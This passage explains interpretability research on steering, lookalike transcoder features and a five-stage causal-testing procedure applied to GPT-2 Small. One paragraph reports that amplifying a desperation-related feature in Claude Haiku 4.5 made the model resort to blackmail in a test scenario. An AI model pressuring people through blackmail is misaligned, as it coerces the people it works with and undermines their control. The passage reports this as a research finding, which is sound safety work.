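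Strong steering can also activate neurons that are inactive in normal processing. For example, if a neuron responds only to readings above 5, and ordinary readings stay below 2, a push of 10 activates it. In AxBench, stronger steering consistently made responses follow the request less well, whichever method supplied the direction.

### Two features for "green"

Features that look alike can have different effects. A research note from Anthropic (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder that Goodfire used on the war prompt. Both features were active on the same token when the model read "What is the color of grass?", and both promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

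The second feature connected most strongly to later features for web colour codes. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from that code to the code for blue. A negative result on one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model never uses a feature.

The researchers then tested whether these connections help predict which feature will steer the output. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with one effective feature in each, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features within each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the effective feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

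| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers deliberately chose features that looked alike. Connections helped only modestly, and ten groups is a small sample.

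The distinction can matter for safety. Researchers amplified several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, and only one made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario. That feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the other features' connections suggested only discussing it.

### From correlation to cause

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage procedure for such claims: state in advance what would count as evidence, extract candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests on different texts, and measure error rates in the intended use. Munigety applied the procedure to GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John, training a small autoencoder on the activations at the last token.

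The autoencoder had latents that were strongly active when a particular name was the correct answer and much less active when that name was the giver. On prompts where a latent's name was the answer, removing that latent reduced the correct name's lead, which was about 3.8, by an average of 0.67. Removing it had little effect on other prompts. With fifteen such latents removed at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly.

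Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, and that the model has redundant pathways. The first conclusion is sound. The evidence for redundancy is weaker, because the latents mostly belong to different names, so removing fifteen of them removes only about one relevant latent per prompt.

More selective latents tended to have smaller effects when removed. The latent for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the answer as when he was the giver, but removing it had an effect of only 0.34. The latent for "Jane" was 19 times as active, and removing it had an effect of 1.16. Across ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few latents, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the common practice of picking the most selective ones.

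In the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the prompts into the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a book to". The latents remained strongly active, and the attention heads known to copy the name worked almost as before. But the average effect of removing a latent fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A latent can therefore remain a good detector on new texts while losing much of its influence on the answer.
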